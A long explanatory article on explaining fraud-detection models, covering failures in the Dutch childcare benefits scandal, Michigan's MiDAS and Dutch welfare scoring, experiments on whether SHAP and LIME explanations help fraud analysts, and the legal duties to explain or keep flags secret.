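A separate problem arose when staff used the scores outside the review process. The ministry told parliament in 2022 that staff had also attached them to reports of suspected abuse, which could then go to fraud teams. This contradicted its statement from the previous December. The model had learned to recognise incorrect applications, whether the mistake was honest or deliberate, so a fraud team that received a score of 0.9 with no further information could easily misread a high risk of error as a high risk of fraud.

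The most damaging failure to explain had little to do with the model. According to Amnesty International, parents who asked what was wrong with their applications often got no answer. An official who had found an unsigned childcare contract could have told the parent so without knowing any of the model's indicators. A reason for the flag also wouldn't have changed the rule that a family could lose its whole benefit over an unsigned contract, or the practice of automatically assuming that parents who had to repay more than €3,000 had acted deliberately or with gross negligence.

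Amnesty International attributes the scandal to many failures, not just the model. The evidence fits the claim that reasons for the flags would have allowed narrower checks and given officials a chance to question the use of nationality. Reasons alone would probably not have prevented the scandal.

### Michigan's MiDAS

The US state of Michigan went further and let software decide many cases without an investigator. Its unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to find people who had claimed benefits dishonestly. In U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), a ruling in a lawsuit over the system, the court describes the process:

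1. MiDAS compared claims with other records and raised a flag, for instance when an employer reported income for somebody who was claiming.
2. It generated a questionnaire for the claimant.
3. It decided whether there was fraud by following logic trees, which are branching sets of if-then questions.
4. It generated a notice of the decision.
5. It began to collect the money.

Collection could include taking tax refunds and part of a person's wages. Staff could carry out any of these steps except generating the questionnaire, but didn't have to.

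According to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), the system flagged 53,633 cases of fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) reports that the state re-examined 22,427 of them and found that 20,965 (93%) were not fraud. The Associated Press (2017) says this error rate applies to cases the computer decided.

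The state could accuse someone without anyone looking at the case. That explains these errors better than complexity does, since if-then questions are about as readable as a detector gets. The agency stopped deciding cases automatically in August 2015, but it kept MiDAS and required staff to verify its findings.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) allows a rough comparison with about 28,000 cases in which staff had already played some part. By May 2017, the agency had reviewed 14,454 of these cases and reversed 6,872, or 47.5%. That is much lower than 93%, but it doesn't prove that staff halved the error rate, since they may have worked on different kinds of case. It does show that involving staff was far from enough to prevent errors.

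The main cause, found in 72% of the reversals, was that the agency had averaged a claimant's quarterly wages over every week of the quarter. Suppose a woman earns $6,000 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, loses her job and claims benefits for the other eight. The average is about $462 a week, so she appears to have hidden wages in all eight weeks of her claim.

A reason such as "earned $462 in a week for which she claimed benefits" would accurately describe this calculation but would be false. A staff member who read it would probably have agreed with the flag. "Quarterly wages of $6,000 divided by 13 weeks" would have been much more useful, because it clearly leaves open when she worked. Averaging accounts for about 4,950 reversals, roughly a third of the cases reviewed. Some of those claimants may still have been dishonest, because the agency reversed such cases unless the employer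 provided weekly figures, and employers often didn't.

Another 15% of the reversals followed new information from claimants the agency had reached. People can supply such information much more easily if they know what they are accused of. The woman in the example could send a dismissal letter, but only if she knew that the dispute was about when she had worked. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reports that state auditors told the agency to explain its accusations better. Government Technology reports that officials refused to say how or why MiDAS had accused people falsely.

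A finding of fraud under Michigan law requires that the claimant was overpaid because of an intentional and material misrepresentation or omission. A mismatch in wages can't establish intent, however clearly somebody explains it. Automation without review was therefore the larger fault in Michigan, and poor reasons made the errors harder for staff to catch and for claimants to contest.

### Rotterdam and Amsterdam

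Showing officials a readable model may still not be enough. Rotterdam used machine learning to score welfare recipients, and investigative journalists at Lighthouse Reports obtained the model after months of negotiations. They used an experiment to show that it systematically cast suspicion on vulnerable groups. They needed the model itself for this, because the reasons for one person's score couldn't have revealed how the model scored everyone else.

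Amsterdam tried to avoid such problems with Smart Check, a system for choosing which welfare applications to investigate further. MIT Technology Review reported on the project in 2025. The city chose an explainable boosting machine, an additive model whose terms an official can read and add up. It left out nationality, sex and age, and when tests still showed bias against people with a migration background, it adjusted the training data. In a live pilot, the system wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often than other applicants, and the city abandoned it.

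A caseworker could have followed every step of one of those scores without seeing the bias. If the model adds 0.4 to a woman's total because she has moved house twice, that term looks the same as it would for a man. The bias shows up only when someone compares how often flags are wrong for women and for men, using the outcomes of many cases. Amsterdam made that comparison during a pilot rather than after years of relying on the system.

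## Experiments on whether explanations help fraud analysts

If the reason for a flag can save analysts several minutes of checking, they should work faster or make fewer mistakes when they see it. Researchers have tested this by giving people flagged cases with and without an explanation and comparing their decisions. People have to see the fraud score in both conditions, because otherwise the score could account for any improvement.

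### Students in place of analysts

In *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019) recruited 159 people, mostly university students, to do a simplified version of a fraud analyst's job, because professional analysts are scarce and busy. The participants judged whether a random forest had been right to classify each case as positive, as an analyst does with a flag.

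In an experiment by Weerts and colleagues, 102 students judged whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, using five facts about each person and the model's score. They judged ten cases without SHAP values, then saw each one again with SHAP values before giving a final answer. They were right 59% of the time without SHAP and 61% with it, and the researchers concluded that any real difference was smaller than five percentage points. On other cases, the students rated their mental effort at 4.7 out of 9 without SHAP and 4.8 with it.

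This was a hard test for SHAP. An attribution should help most when a screen holds too many details to take in, and with only five facts there was little to filter out. The students had also committed to an answer before they saw the explanation.

A second experiment, about school grades, avoided both problems. Its 57 participants, mainly graduate students, saw 13 facts about each pupil, either with or without SHAP values. Accuracy and effort again did not differ significantly, but the estimated effect on accuracy was imprecise. If participants were right 60% of the time without SHAP, the 95% interval for their accuracy with it would run from about 42% to 80%.

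SHAP influenced what the participants thought about. Of the 29 people who had SHAP values, 11 mentioned one pupil's absences, compared with 2 of the 20 who didn't have them. In the income experiment, one group of students thought a score was too low because SHAP attributed it to a capital gain, which made no sense to them. An explanation can therefore change how people reason without making their answers more accurate. But students can't judge a reason for a fraud flag the way an experienced analyst can, so the experiment had to be repeated with professionals.

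### Three analysts at an online retailer

Jesus and colleagues, who found that SHAP, LIME and TreeInterpreter often give different reasons for the same flag, also tested whether any of those reasons helped analysts. Three professional fraud analysts approved or declined past payments, half of them fraudulent, that the retailer's detector could not classify with enough certainty. The analysts worked first with the payment details alone, then with the detector's score added, and finally with a list of six features as well.

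| What the analysts saw | Payments | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Honest payments declined | Seconds per payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Details only | 200 | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 |
| Details and score | 200 | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 |
| The same, with LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 |
| The same, with TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 |
| The same, with SHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 |

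The score made the analysts 15 seconds faster but 11 percentage points less accurate. With it, they did hardly better than if they had approved every payment, which would have been right half the time. Explanations appeared to recover between 5 and 9 of those 11 points.

That recovery was not statistically significant for any of the three explainers, although a later paper by some of the same researchers describes it as significant. The margin of error when comparing 200 decisions with 300 is about nine points, so even SHAP's gain of 8.7 points could be due to chance. All three analysts also went through the stages in the same order, so they may have done better in the last stage because they had got used to working with a score.

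The task was unrealistic because half the payments were fraudulent. Analysts who expect most payments to be legitimate will approve too many in such a sample, and these analysts never caught more than 36% of the fraud.

A few dozen of the payments in each stage were reviewed by all three analysts, so Jesus and colleagues could measure agreement. On average, two analysts made the same decision 77% of the time with the details alone, 63% with the score and 85% with LIME. High agreement doesn't necessarily mean good decisions, because analysts who approve nearly everything will also agree with one another. With LIME, the analysts caught only 27% of the fraud. They also rated it as less helpful for working quickly than the other two explainers.

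### Measuring mistakes in money

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning*, repeated the experiment with the same retailer and the same three analysts, but made it more like their daily work.

The retailer's detector, a random forest, scores each payment from 0 to 1,000. The system automatically approves the 82.1% of payments that score below 500 and declines the 3.2% that score above 617. Payments in the review band, from 500 to 617, go to analysts, along with some that the retailer's own rules pick out. Each condition in the experiment had 500 payments, of which about 15% were fraudulent, matching the real rate among payments under review.

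Analysts could now also escalate a payment to a senior colleague. The researchers assumed that the colleague would always decide correctly, but they added 600 seconds to the decision time.

Approving every payment would now be 85% accurate, so instead of accuracy Amarasinghe and colleagues used percent dollar regret, the share of possible revenue that the retailer loses through wrong decisions:

regret = [(β + δλ) × value of honest payments declined + α × value of frauds approved] / [(1 + λ) × value of all honest payments]

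The four constants describe the retailer's business:

- λ = 3 is a customer's future worth, as a multiple of the current payment.
- β = 0.5 is the chance that declining an honest payment loses the sale.
- δ = 0.1 is the chance that it loses the customer for good.
- α = 3 is the cost of approving a fraud, as a multiple of the payment. (The paper prints −3, but the formula needs a positive number.)

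Declining an honest payment of $100 therefore costs (0.5 + 0.1 × 3) × $100 = $80, while approving a fraudulent one costs $300.

Suppose an analyst reviews 20 payments of $100 each, including three frauds. The 17 honest payments are worth $400 each to the retailer, or $6,800 in total. If she declines two honest payments and approves one fraud, she loses $160 on the declined payments and $300 on the fraud. Her regret is the total loss of $460 divided by $6,800, or 6.8%. It would be 13.2% if she approved everything and 20% if she declined everything.

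Some of the constants are educated guesses. The data showed that customers came back 2.3 times on average within a year, but not how often a declined customer paid with another card. The researchers therefore recalculated the results with a range of values, such as 1 to 6 for α and 0 to 5 for λ. No combination produced a significant difference in regret between any two conditions.

### Faster with a score, slower with an explanation

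The experiment also included two kinds of fake explanation. One listed features picked at random, and the other listed irrelevant ones, such as the last two digits of the card number or the seconds in the payment's timestamp.

| What the analysts saw | Regret | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Honest payments declined | Escalated | Seconds per payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Details only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 18.7% | 5.9% | 79.2 |
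| Details and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 12.0% | 2.2% | 51.3 |
| The same, with SHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 10.6% | 3.2% | 67.3 |
| The same, with TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 12.1% | 2.8% | 65.6 |
| The same, with LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 8.0% | 2.6% | 57.7 |
| The same, with random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 10.0% | 1.2% | 56.3 |
| The same, with irrelevant features | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.5% | 1.6% | 62.2 |

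The score cut the average time per payment from 79 to 51 seconds, mostly by reducing escalations, each of which adds 600 seconds. Without this added time, the averages would be about 44 and 38 seconds, so the score saved analysts only about six seconds of their own time per payment.

Explanations again slowed the analysts, significantly so for SHAP and TreeInterpreter. Regret was slightly higher with every explanation method, but not significantly. LIME had the highest accuracy and the highest regret. With LIME, the analysts declined fewer legitimate payments but caught less fraud, and a missed fraud costs nearly four times as much as a declined legitimate payment of the same size.

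The real explanations did no better than the fake ones. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the analysts had learned to ignore explanations by the time they saw the fake ones, which came last. But the analysts were apparently still reading the fake explanations, or at least being slowed down by them. Excluding the time added for escalations, they spent about 49 seconds on a payment when the explanation listed random features and 53 when it listed irrelevant ones, compared with 38 when they had only the score.

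The analysts could tell real explanations from fake ones. They said they were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone, 27% with SHAP, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME. With fake explanations, their confidence was about the same as with the score alone. They also rated the quality of the information much lower, even though they still had the payment details and the score.

LIME therefore produced the most confidence and the most costly decisions, though the difference in cost could be due to chance. This is a good reason to distrust studies that only ask analysts for their opinion. In *Case-Based Reasoning for Assisting Domain Experts in Processing Fraud Alerts*, Rabobank analysts rated the display of similar past cases 5.64 out of 7 for usefulness on average, and the same doubt applies to that rating.

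Amarasinghe and colleagues attribute the contrast with the earlier experiment to that experiment's design, including its artificial fraud rate, but that can't be the whole explanation. If half of the payments in the later experiment had been frauds and the analysts had made errors at the same rates, they would have been less accurate with explanations (64% to 65%) than with the score (about 69%), whereas explanations appeared to help in the earlier experiment. The analysts may have behaved differently when frauds were common, but chance could also account for much of the reversal.

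### Benefits the experiment could have missed

The later experiment is better, but it was too small to rule out a useful effect. *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (Martin, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives 90% intervals for the analysts' regret of 6.8% to 11.2% with the score alone and 7.8% to 11.6% with SHAP. These intervals are compatible with SHAP cutting regret by about a quarter or raising it by more than a third. Each condition contained only about 75 frauds, so a few expensive ones could change the result.

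Only these three analysts were available for this work, so the researchers couldn't give explanations to one group and withhold them from another. The researchers assigned payments to conditions at random, but all the analysts again started with the details, then got the score, then the explanations. Practice could account for some of the time the score seemed to save, but it can't account for the explanations slowing the analysts down, since by then they had even more experience.

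The choice of payments also affects how useful explanations are. A score between 500 and 617 often means that the evidence is mixed, so an explanation may list several weak reasons that partly cancel out. Payments with very high scores might have clearer reasons, but this retailer declines them without asking an analyst. Investigators at the bank that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues describe check the highest-scoring payments, so explanations could be more useful there.

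The experiment used a random forest as the detector and tested only feature attributions as explanations, so it can't show whether analysts would benefit from counterfactuals, the points table of a readable model, or attributions for a neural network.

The task also left out some of the main uses of reasons. The analysts were reviewing old payments, so they couldn't call a cardholder and ask about a new delivery address. The experiment counted every escalation as 600 seconds, so a reason that helped the senior colleague finish in two minutes wouldn't have improved the result. The experiment didn't measure whether analysts noticed a faulty detector or recognised a new kind of fraud from the reasons on many flags.

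Quick payment reviews are also a poor guide to long insurance investigations, where an extra 15 seconds of reading would hardly matter.

### What the analysts wanted

After the experiment, Amarasinghe and colleagues interviewed the three analysts, who had each used the explanations differently. One found them helpful for choosing where to look, as long as they usually matched the analyst's own experience. Another stopped using them when they didn't make sense, and worked faster as a result. The third carefully checked them against the payment details, but expected to speed up if they proved trustworthy.

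This checking may account for some of the lost time, since an analyst who reads "new delivery address" and then scrolls through the record to confirm it has done an extra task. The analysts asked for explanations they could easily verify, and one suggested putting all the important information in a single window. Highlighting the address where it already appears on the screen would be one way to make the explanation easier to verify.

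They also wanted to know whether a reason matched the way their team usually made decisions, and how accurate similar explanations had been on earlier payments. SHAP and LIME can't provide this information, but showing similar past flags and their outcomes could provide some of it.

Analysts normally get regular feedback on how well they are doing and which payments they got wrong. The experiment gave them none, so they had little chance to learn which reasons to trust. A longer trial could begin with a training period that includes feedback and then measure only later decisions. Managers also change what they want from analysts, for instance by asking for faster reviews around Black Friday, so an explanation that takes too long to read then might be useful when speed matters less.

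### Software in place of analysts

Experiments with professionals are expensive, so Martin and colleagues tried replacing the retailer's analysts with software. They trained random forests to predict fraud from what the analysts had seen: the payment details, the score and, in some versions, an explanation. If an explanation improved the predictions, it might be worth testing on people.

The simulated analysts had a regret of 9.7% without an explanation, 8.1% with SHAP, 7.1% with TreeInterpreter and 10.3% with LIME. The intervals overlapped, so no explainer was clearly better than no explanation. Martin and colleagues note that this matches the result with real analysts, and they propose such simulations as a cheap way to choose explainers for human experiments.

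The match is weak support for that proposal, because a simulation that couldn't detect any benefit would have produced the same result. The simulated analysts also did no better than the detector's original score at predicting whether a real analyst would decline a particular payment. And an explanation is mainly supposed to help a person decide where to look, which the simulated analysts don't need because software can process all 112 features every time.

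Martin and colleagues also used the simulation to test a shorter screen that left out the payment details and showed only the score and the six listed features. Regret barely changed with TreeInterpreter, from 7.1% to 7.2%, but rose from 10.3% to 15.2% with LIME. A screen with six features would be quicker to read than one with 112.

However, real analysts might not accept it. The researchers asked them to rate each feature's importance from 0 to 4 for different kinds of fraudulent and honest payments. The features in the explanations averaged 2.1 to 2.2 for frauds but 1.2 to 1.3 for honest payments. A few features can reveal a fraud, but the analysts said that many features matter about equally when a payment is honest. Since most payments in the review band are honest, an analyst who sees only six features would often lack the information she needs to clear one.

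### A larger experiment with Shapley values

In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues tested eight versions of Shapley values, which differ in what they use as a comparison. The 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, reviewed 3,735 cases in total. One of the five data sets contained real card payments, and the others covered maternal health, income and credit risk.

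Participants saw the score and the full record. Except in a control condition, they also saw a chart of the four features with the largest attributions. Short phrases such as "Age value of 70 is high" described the attributions. The researchers varied the kind of explanation at random, so practice effects were less of a problem than in the experiments at the retailer.

No version of the explanation significantly improved accuracy. The odds of a correct decision ranged from 0.76 to 1.19 times the odds without an explanation. If people were right 80% of the time without an explanation, they would be right about 75% to 83% of the time with one. No version made the typical decision faster, and one that used zero as the baseline for every feature made it about 16% slower.

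Three of the eight versions raised the odds of a more confident answer by about half. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues describe the increase in confidence as consistent, but at least two versions had little or no clear effect. The researchers warn of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. Higher confidence without higher accuracy is a reasonable cause for concern, but a more direct test would check whether explanations make people more likely to follow a wrong score. Participants made many more mistakes when the detector's score was far from the truth. They may have been following the score, or those cases may have been hard for both people and software.

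The experiment also casts doubt on choosing explanations by automatic tests alone. Higher scores on standard measures, including one for faithfulness, didn't predict that people would find an explanation clearer or feel more confident. People tended to be less confident when explanations concentrated on fewer features. A bank still needs to test faithfulness, but that test doesn't measure whether an analyst will find the explanation useful.

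This study had many more participants than the retailer's experiment, but most of them weren't fraud analysts. The main results also combine five different tasks, and the researchers measured the share of correct decisions rather than the money lost through mistakes. The study strengthens the evidence that attributions often make people more confident without making them more accurate, but it provides less evidence about professionals reviewing fraud.

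The phrases on the screen followed directly from the attributions. A case summary written by a language model can combine facts from the whole file, so it might save reading time even if attributions don't. A fair experiment would compare analysts given the score and a summary with analysts given only the score. It should also include a control like the retailer's irrelevant features, such as a fluent summary of facts unrelated to fraud.

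## What the law requires to be explained, and what may be kept secret

The experiments measured whether a reason helps an analyst decide. An investigator may also have to give a reason to someone else, such as the police, the bank's supervisor or the customer. The laws differ in what they require to be explained. Several concern the evidence against a customer or the decision to act, and require little explanation of how a detector computed its score.

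### Reports to the authorities

US banks must file a suspicious activity report when they suspect certain crimes, including fraud and money laundering. The report goes to FinCEN, a bureau of the US Treasury, and contains a written account of what happened. FinCEN's *SAR Narrative Guidance Package* explains that law enforcement agencies rely on these accounts in their investigations. According to ABA Banking Journal (2019), the account should cover who, what, when, where, why and how, and describe what was unusual enough to cause suspicion.

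Suppose a detector gives a score of 0.91 to an $18,000 transfer from a retired teacher's account. This invented table shows how far the bank could get without an investigation:

| Question | Score and payment record | After an investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Who is doing it? | Somebody with the teacher's login | Probably not the teacher, who denies making the transfer |
| What are they using? | An online transfer | The same |
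| When? | 14 May, 10:42 | 40 minutes after a password reset |
| Where? | To an account at another bank | From a device the teacher has never used |
| Why is it suspicious? | The score was 0.91 | She had never paid this company, and the transfer took most of her savings |
| How did it happen? | Blank | A caller posing as the bank talked her into reading out a code |

The payment record is enough to answer the easy questions. The score is relevant only to the "why" row, and it doesn't describe anything unusual about the transfer. A detective told only that "the software gave it 0.91" would have to start over.

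The bank has to explain why it is suspicious, not how the software calculated the score. If the investigator finds a password reset in the login history, she can write a good report even if the detector reacted to something else. A bank can therefore use a black box and still file proper reports. But if the detector gives her no reason to guide her search and she finds nothing, she has a high score and no grounds to write down. She will probably close the case, and if the detector was right, the bank has missed a fraud.

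The European Union has similar rules in its 2024 anti-money-laundering regulation, which will apply to banks from 10 July 2027. A bank's suspicion must rest on such things as the customer's characteristics, the size and pattern of the transactions, where the money came from, or any other circumstance known to the bank. It seems weak to argue that a high score is itself a known circumstance, because a score only summarises what the bank already knows, and the bank must also record the information and circumstances it considered. It must keep this record for five years after the customer relationship ends, even if it decided not to report anything.

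Investigators don't have to establish what crime was committed before they report. The same regulation protects staff who report in good faith, even if they didn't know exactly which crime was involved and even if no crime had occurred.

### The bank's supervisor

A supervisor cares more about whether the detector works overall than about any one transfer. US banking agencies replaced their main guidance on this in April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) supersedes a 2011 letter and a 2021 statement on anti-money-laundering models. It describes good practice as having independent experts challenge a model, comparing its outputs with what later happened, and monitoring it for declining performance.

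The guidance doesn't call for a reason with every flag, so a bank could follow it closely and still send its analysts scores without explanations. It mentions "interpretability measures" once, alongside comparison with other models, as a practical way to check whether a model's design makes sense when its theory is hard to evaluate.

It is also not enforceable. The agencies won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or unsafe practices. They expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

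The guidance's definition of "model" excludes fixed rules with no statistical theory behind them, which would leave out most of the blocking rules that investigators write by hand. It also excludes generative AI, such as a language model that rates payments or summarises alerts, although the agencies still expect banks to control such tools. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the agency that supervises national banks, announces a request for information on how banks use AI, including generative AI.

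The guidance accepts that a bank may never receive the code or training data for a detector it buys from a vendor, but still counts understanding the product's design, development data and performance as sound practice. When the vendor keeps trade secrets, the bank has reason to test the product more from the outside, and it remains responsible for how it uses the scores.

### The customer

European customers have the strongest claim to an explanation when software alone makes a decision that seriously affects them. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), as it stood when the EU's highest court interpreted it in 2025, allows such decisions only if a contract requires them, the customer has explicitly consented, or a law with suitable safeguards authorises them. In the first two cases, the customer can ask for a human to intervene, give her side and contest the result.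 Article 15 entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

The case that settled what this phrase means began when a mobile operator in Austria refused a customer, called CK in the judgment, a €10-a-month phone contract because an automated assessment had found her not creditworthy. The firm that made the assessment told her it had weighted certain facts about her equally. The score it sent her suggested that her credit was very good, the opposite of the finding the operator had acted on.

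An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought CK should receive the formula, her value for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the firm's account. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union instead held that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not satisfy that right, because neither is concise or intelligible enough. The firm also couldn't use the complexity of its system as an excuse for not explaining.

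This fits the technical evidence rather well, since a bank could publish all 10,000 weights without explaining its decision. The judges suggested it could be enough to tell the customer how far a change in her data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. For the flagged card payment, a bank could write: "We would have accepted this payment if your phone had been in the same country as your card."

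The words "actually applied" also mean that an explanation has to be faithful to what the detector did. This is harder to achieve, because a reason code might tell the same customer only that her card was abroad. The Court didn't set a test for how closely an explanation has to match the detector, and since SHAP and LIME often produce different lists of reasons, a company could pick the more convenient one.

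It is uncertain how often this right helps people flagged for fraud. If an analyst considers the payment and makes the decision herself, the decision is not fully automated. But in an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court had ruled that a score can itself be the automated decision when the company that receives it relies heavily on it. A decision may therefore still count as automated if an analyst approves every high score without looking at the payment. The effect on the customer must also be serious. Closing her only bank account should qualify, but declining one payment that she can make with another card might not.

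From July 2027, the EU's anti-money-laundering regulation will also allow banks to use AI to decide whether to accept, keep or refuse a customer, as long as a person meaningfully intervenes. The customer can obtain an explanation and challenge the decision, except in relation to a report of suspicion.

That exception could be read narrowly or widely. Suppose a bank reports a customer and then closes his account for the same reasons. On a narrow reading, the bank has to hide the report but still explain the closure, while on a wide reading it can refuse to explain anything that follows from the report. An honest explanation of the closure might reveal the report, so the narrow reading may be hard to apply in the cases where the customer most wants an answer.

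In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles a refused credit applicant to the specific principal reasons for the refusal. The lender can't simply reply that she failed to reach the qualifying score. The rule generally doesn't treat a declined card payment in a shop as a refusal of credit, so a lender has a greater duty to explain when it rejects a card application over a suspected stolen identity than when it blocks a customer's €640 phone purchase.

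### The AI Act's exemption for financial fraud

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on uses it lists as high-risk. Makers must design those systems so that the organisations using them and the staff overseeing them can interpret the output. People affected by a decision can ask what part the system played. Of the laws discussed here, the Act comes closest to giving investigators themselves a right to understand a flag.

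Most private fraud detection is not subject to them. The list includes systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness, with an exception for those that detect financial fraud. A detector that scores card payments wouldn't need the exception, since it doesn't judge whether anybody can repay a loan. The exception matters where the two tasks overlap, as when a lender's software checks loan applications for false identities and the result affects who gets a loan.

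The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) set out four separate entries for essential services, and only the one on credit has an exception for fraud detection. Another entry covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether somebody is eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them, so a benefits office can't avoid the high-risk rules just by calling its system a fraud detector.

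An office could also argue that software that only selects files for checking, as in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, leaves the evaluation to the official. The Commission's draft counts against this because it includes singling people out for further inspection among the harms that put these systems on the list, and it treats a check made after an office has granted a benefit as an evaluation of eligibility too. But the remark about inspections explains why the entry exists and isn't part of its definition, so an office would have some grounds to contest the point.

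The draft also excludes tax remission from the entry, because it isn't a benefit or service as such. A family could then have more protection when an office checks its housing benefit than when it checks a claim for tax relief.

The Irish law firm William Fry points out that the entry on life and health insurance has no fraud exception either. A system that sets prices stays high-risk even if it also looks for fraud, unless the fraud detection is really a separate system with its own purpose. The entry covers risk assessment and pricing, so a separate system that only examines claims would seem to fall outside it.

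The Commission's guidelines are still a draft, and it plans to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems* explains that the guidelines are not binding and that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The EU has postponed the start of the duties for these uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

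### A risk model that even the judges couldn't see

The Dutch government used SyRI (System Risk Indication) to detect fraud with benefits, allowances and taxes. The system combined data from different public bodies and reported people who seemed to deserve investigation. OpenGlobalRights' *Landmark judgment from Netherlands on digital welfare states* describes nearly a decade of pilot projects without a specific legal basis, followed by a law that passed in 2014 without meaningful debate.

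A coalition of campaigners sued. *Curtailing the surveillance state*, an Asser Institute interview published before the judgment, shows that the two sides disagreed about what the system was. The ministry claimed it only compared a limited set of data, while the coalition called it data mining and risk profiling on a very large scale. Examining the risk model could have resolved this, but the government kept the model secret from both the coalition and the court.

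On 5 February 2020, The Hague District Court (2020) ruled that the law behind SyRI violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life. Rechtenadvies (2020), a Dutch legal blog, summarises the court's main reasoning. A state may intrude on private life to fight fraud only as far as is necessary and proportionate. Without insight into the risk indicators and the model, or other safeguards to compensate, the court couldn't conclude that the intrusion would always meet that test. The court also had no information on how the government validated the model or verified its indicators (Rechtenadvies, 2020).

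The government's model may have been sensible, but the government lost the case partly because nobody outside could confirm that. A state that hides its model from judges as well as fraudsters can't use the model's quality in its own defence.

The judgment is narrower than some accounts suggest. The court reviewed a law, not a flag on a particular person, and it didn't hold that governments have to publish their risk models. Other safeguards, such as an independent body that inspected the model and reported its error rates, might have been enough without publication. The government would still have had to answer the court's other objections, including the weak limits on what data it could combine.

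The Court of Justice later ruled on a similar conflict in the Dun & Bradstreet case. A company that believes an explanation would expose a trade secret must give the allegedly secret information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. An Austrian rule that normally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake conflicted with EU law, because the authority or court must weigh each case.

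### What secrecy protects

FICO argues that opening the black box to the public would help criminals evade detection, and doubts that customers or regulators would ever ask for this. FICO has a commercial interest in secrecy, but the argument is still good, because fraudsters who know a rule can often work around it.

This argument justifies keeping live rules, weights and thresholds from the public, but it is a much weaker reason to hide what kinds of data a detector uses. Learning that a benefits office uses nationality doesn't help a fraudster, because he can't easily change his, but it gives everyone else the chance to object. The argument also doesn't apply to error rates, because a bank can publish how many of its flags turn out to be false without telling anybody how to avoid being flagged.

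Explanations to individual customers are a harder case, because a fraudster can pose as a customer and ask for one. The counterfactual that the Court of Justice recommends is also what a fraudster would most want. A bank can reduce the risk by naming the kind of fact that mattered without giving the cut-off, or by confirming who is asking before it explains a decision. It cannot refuse altogether just because it prefers to. Article 23 of the GDPR allows countries to restrict these rights, but only through legislation that is necessary and proportionate and leaves the core of the rights intact.

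The ban on tipping off has a different purpose, which is to stop a bank from warning a suspect that the authorities may be looking at him and so giving him time to move the money or destroy evidence. In the United States, FinCEN's *Bank Secrecy Act Suspicious Activity Report (BSA-SAR)* treats both the report and any information that would reveal its existence as confidential. The EU's regulation also covers the assessment that comes before a report. A bank may not tell a customer that it is assessing or has assessed his transactions for suspicion, even if it cleared him.

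This harms honest people. Under the same regulation, a bank that suspects a payment must hold it until it has filed a report, and can generally go ahead if the authorities haven't told it otherwise within three working days. A customer waiting for that payment can't learn why it is late. An investigator can still ask him what the payment is for, but she has to choose a question that doesn't reveal the assessment, so she benefits less from specific questions than she would in an ordinary insurance claim.

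The ban on tipping off covers a particular customer's case, not general discussion of warning signs. Telling bank staff that a sudden burst of transfers can be a warning sign doesn't break it. The EU's new anti-money-laundering authority must itself issue guidelines on the signs of suspicious activity by July 2027.

Neither kind of secrecy justifies withholding the reasons for a flag from the investigator. She writes the report that the tipping-off rule protects, so the rule can't be meant to hide it from her. FICO itself offers its reason codes as an aid to investigation. The Dutch benefits office didn't need to hide the reasons from its own officials to keep the model from fraudsters.

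A bank can limit the damage from leaks without withholding reasons from investigators. An analyst needs only the reasons for the case in front of her, which reveal far less than the full model, and the bank can log who opened which file. The risk of leaks is still the best argument for withholding reasons, because a bank with thousands of analysts has to expect a few dishonest or careless ones. But a dishonest analyst can already do more direct damage by clearing an accomplice's flag, even if she doesn't know what raised it.
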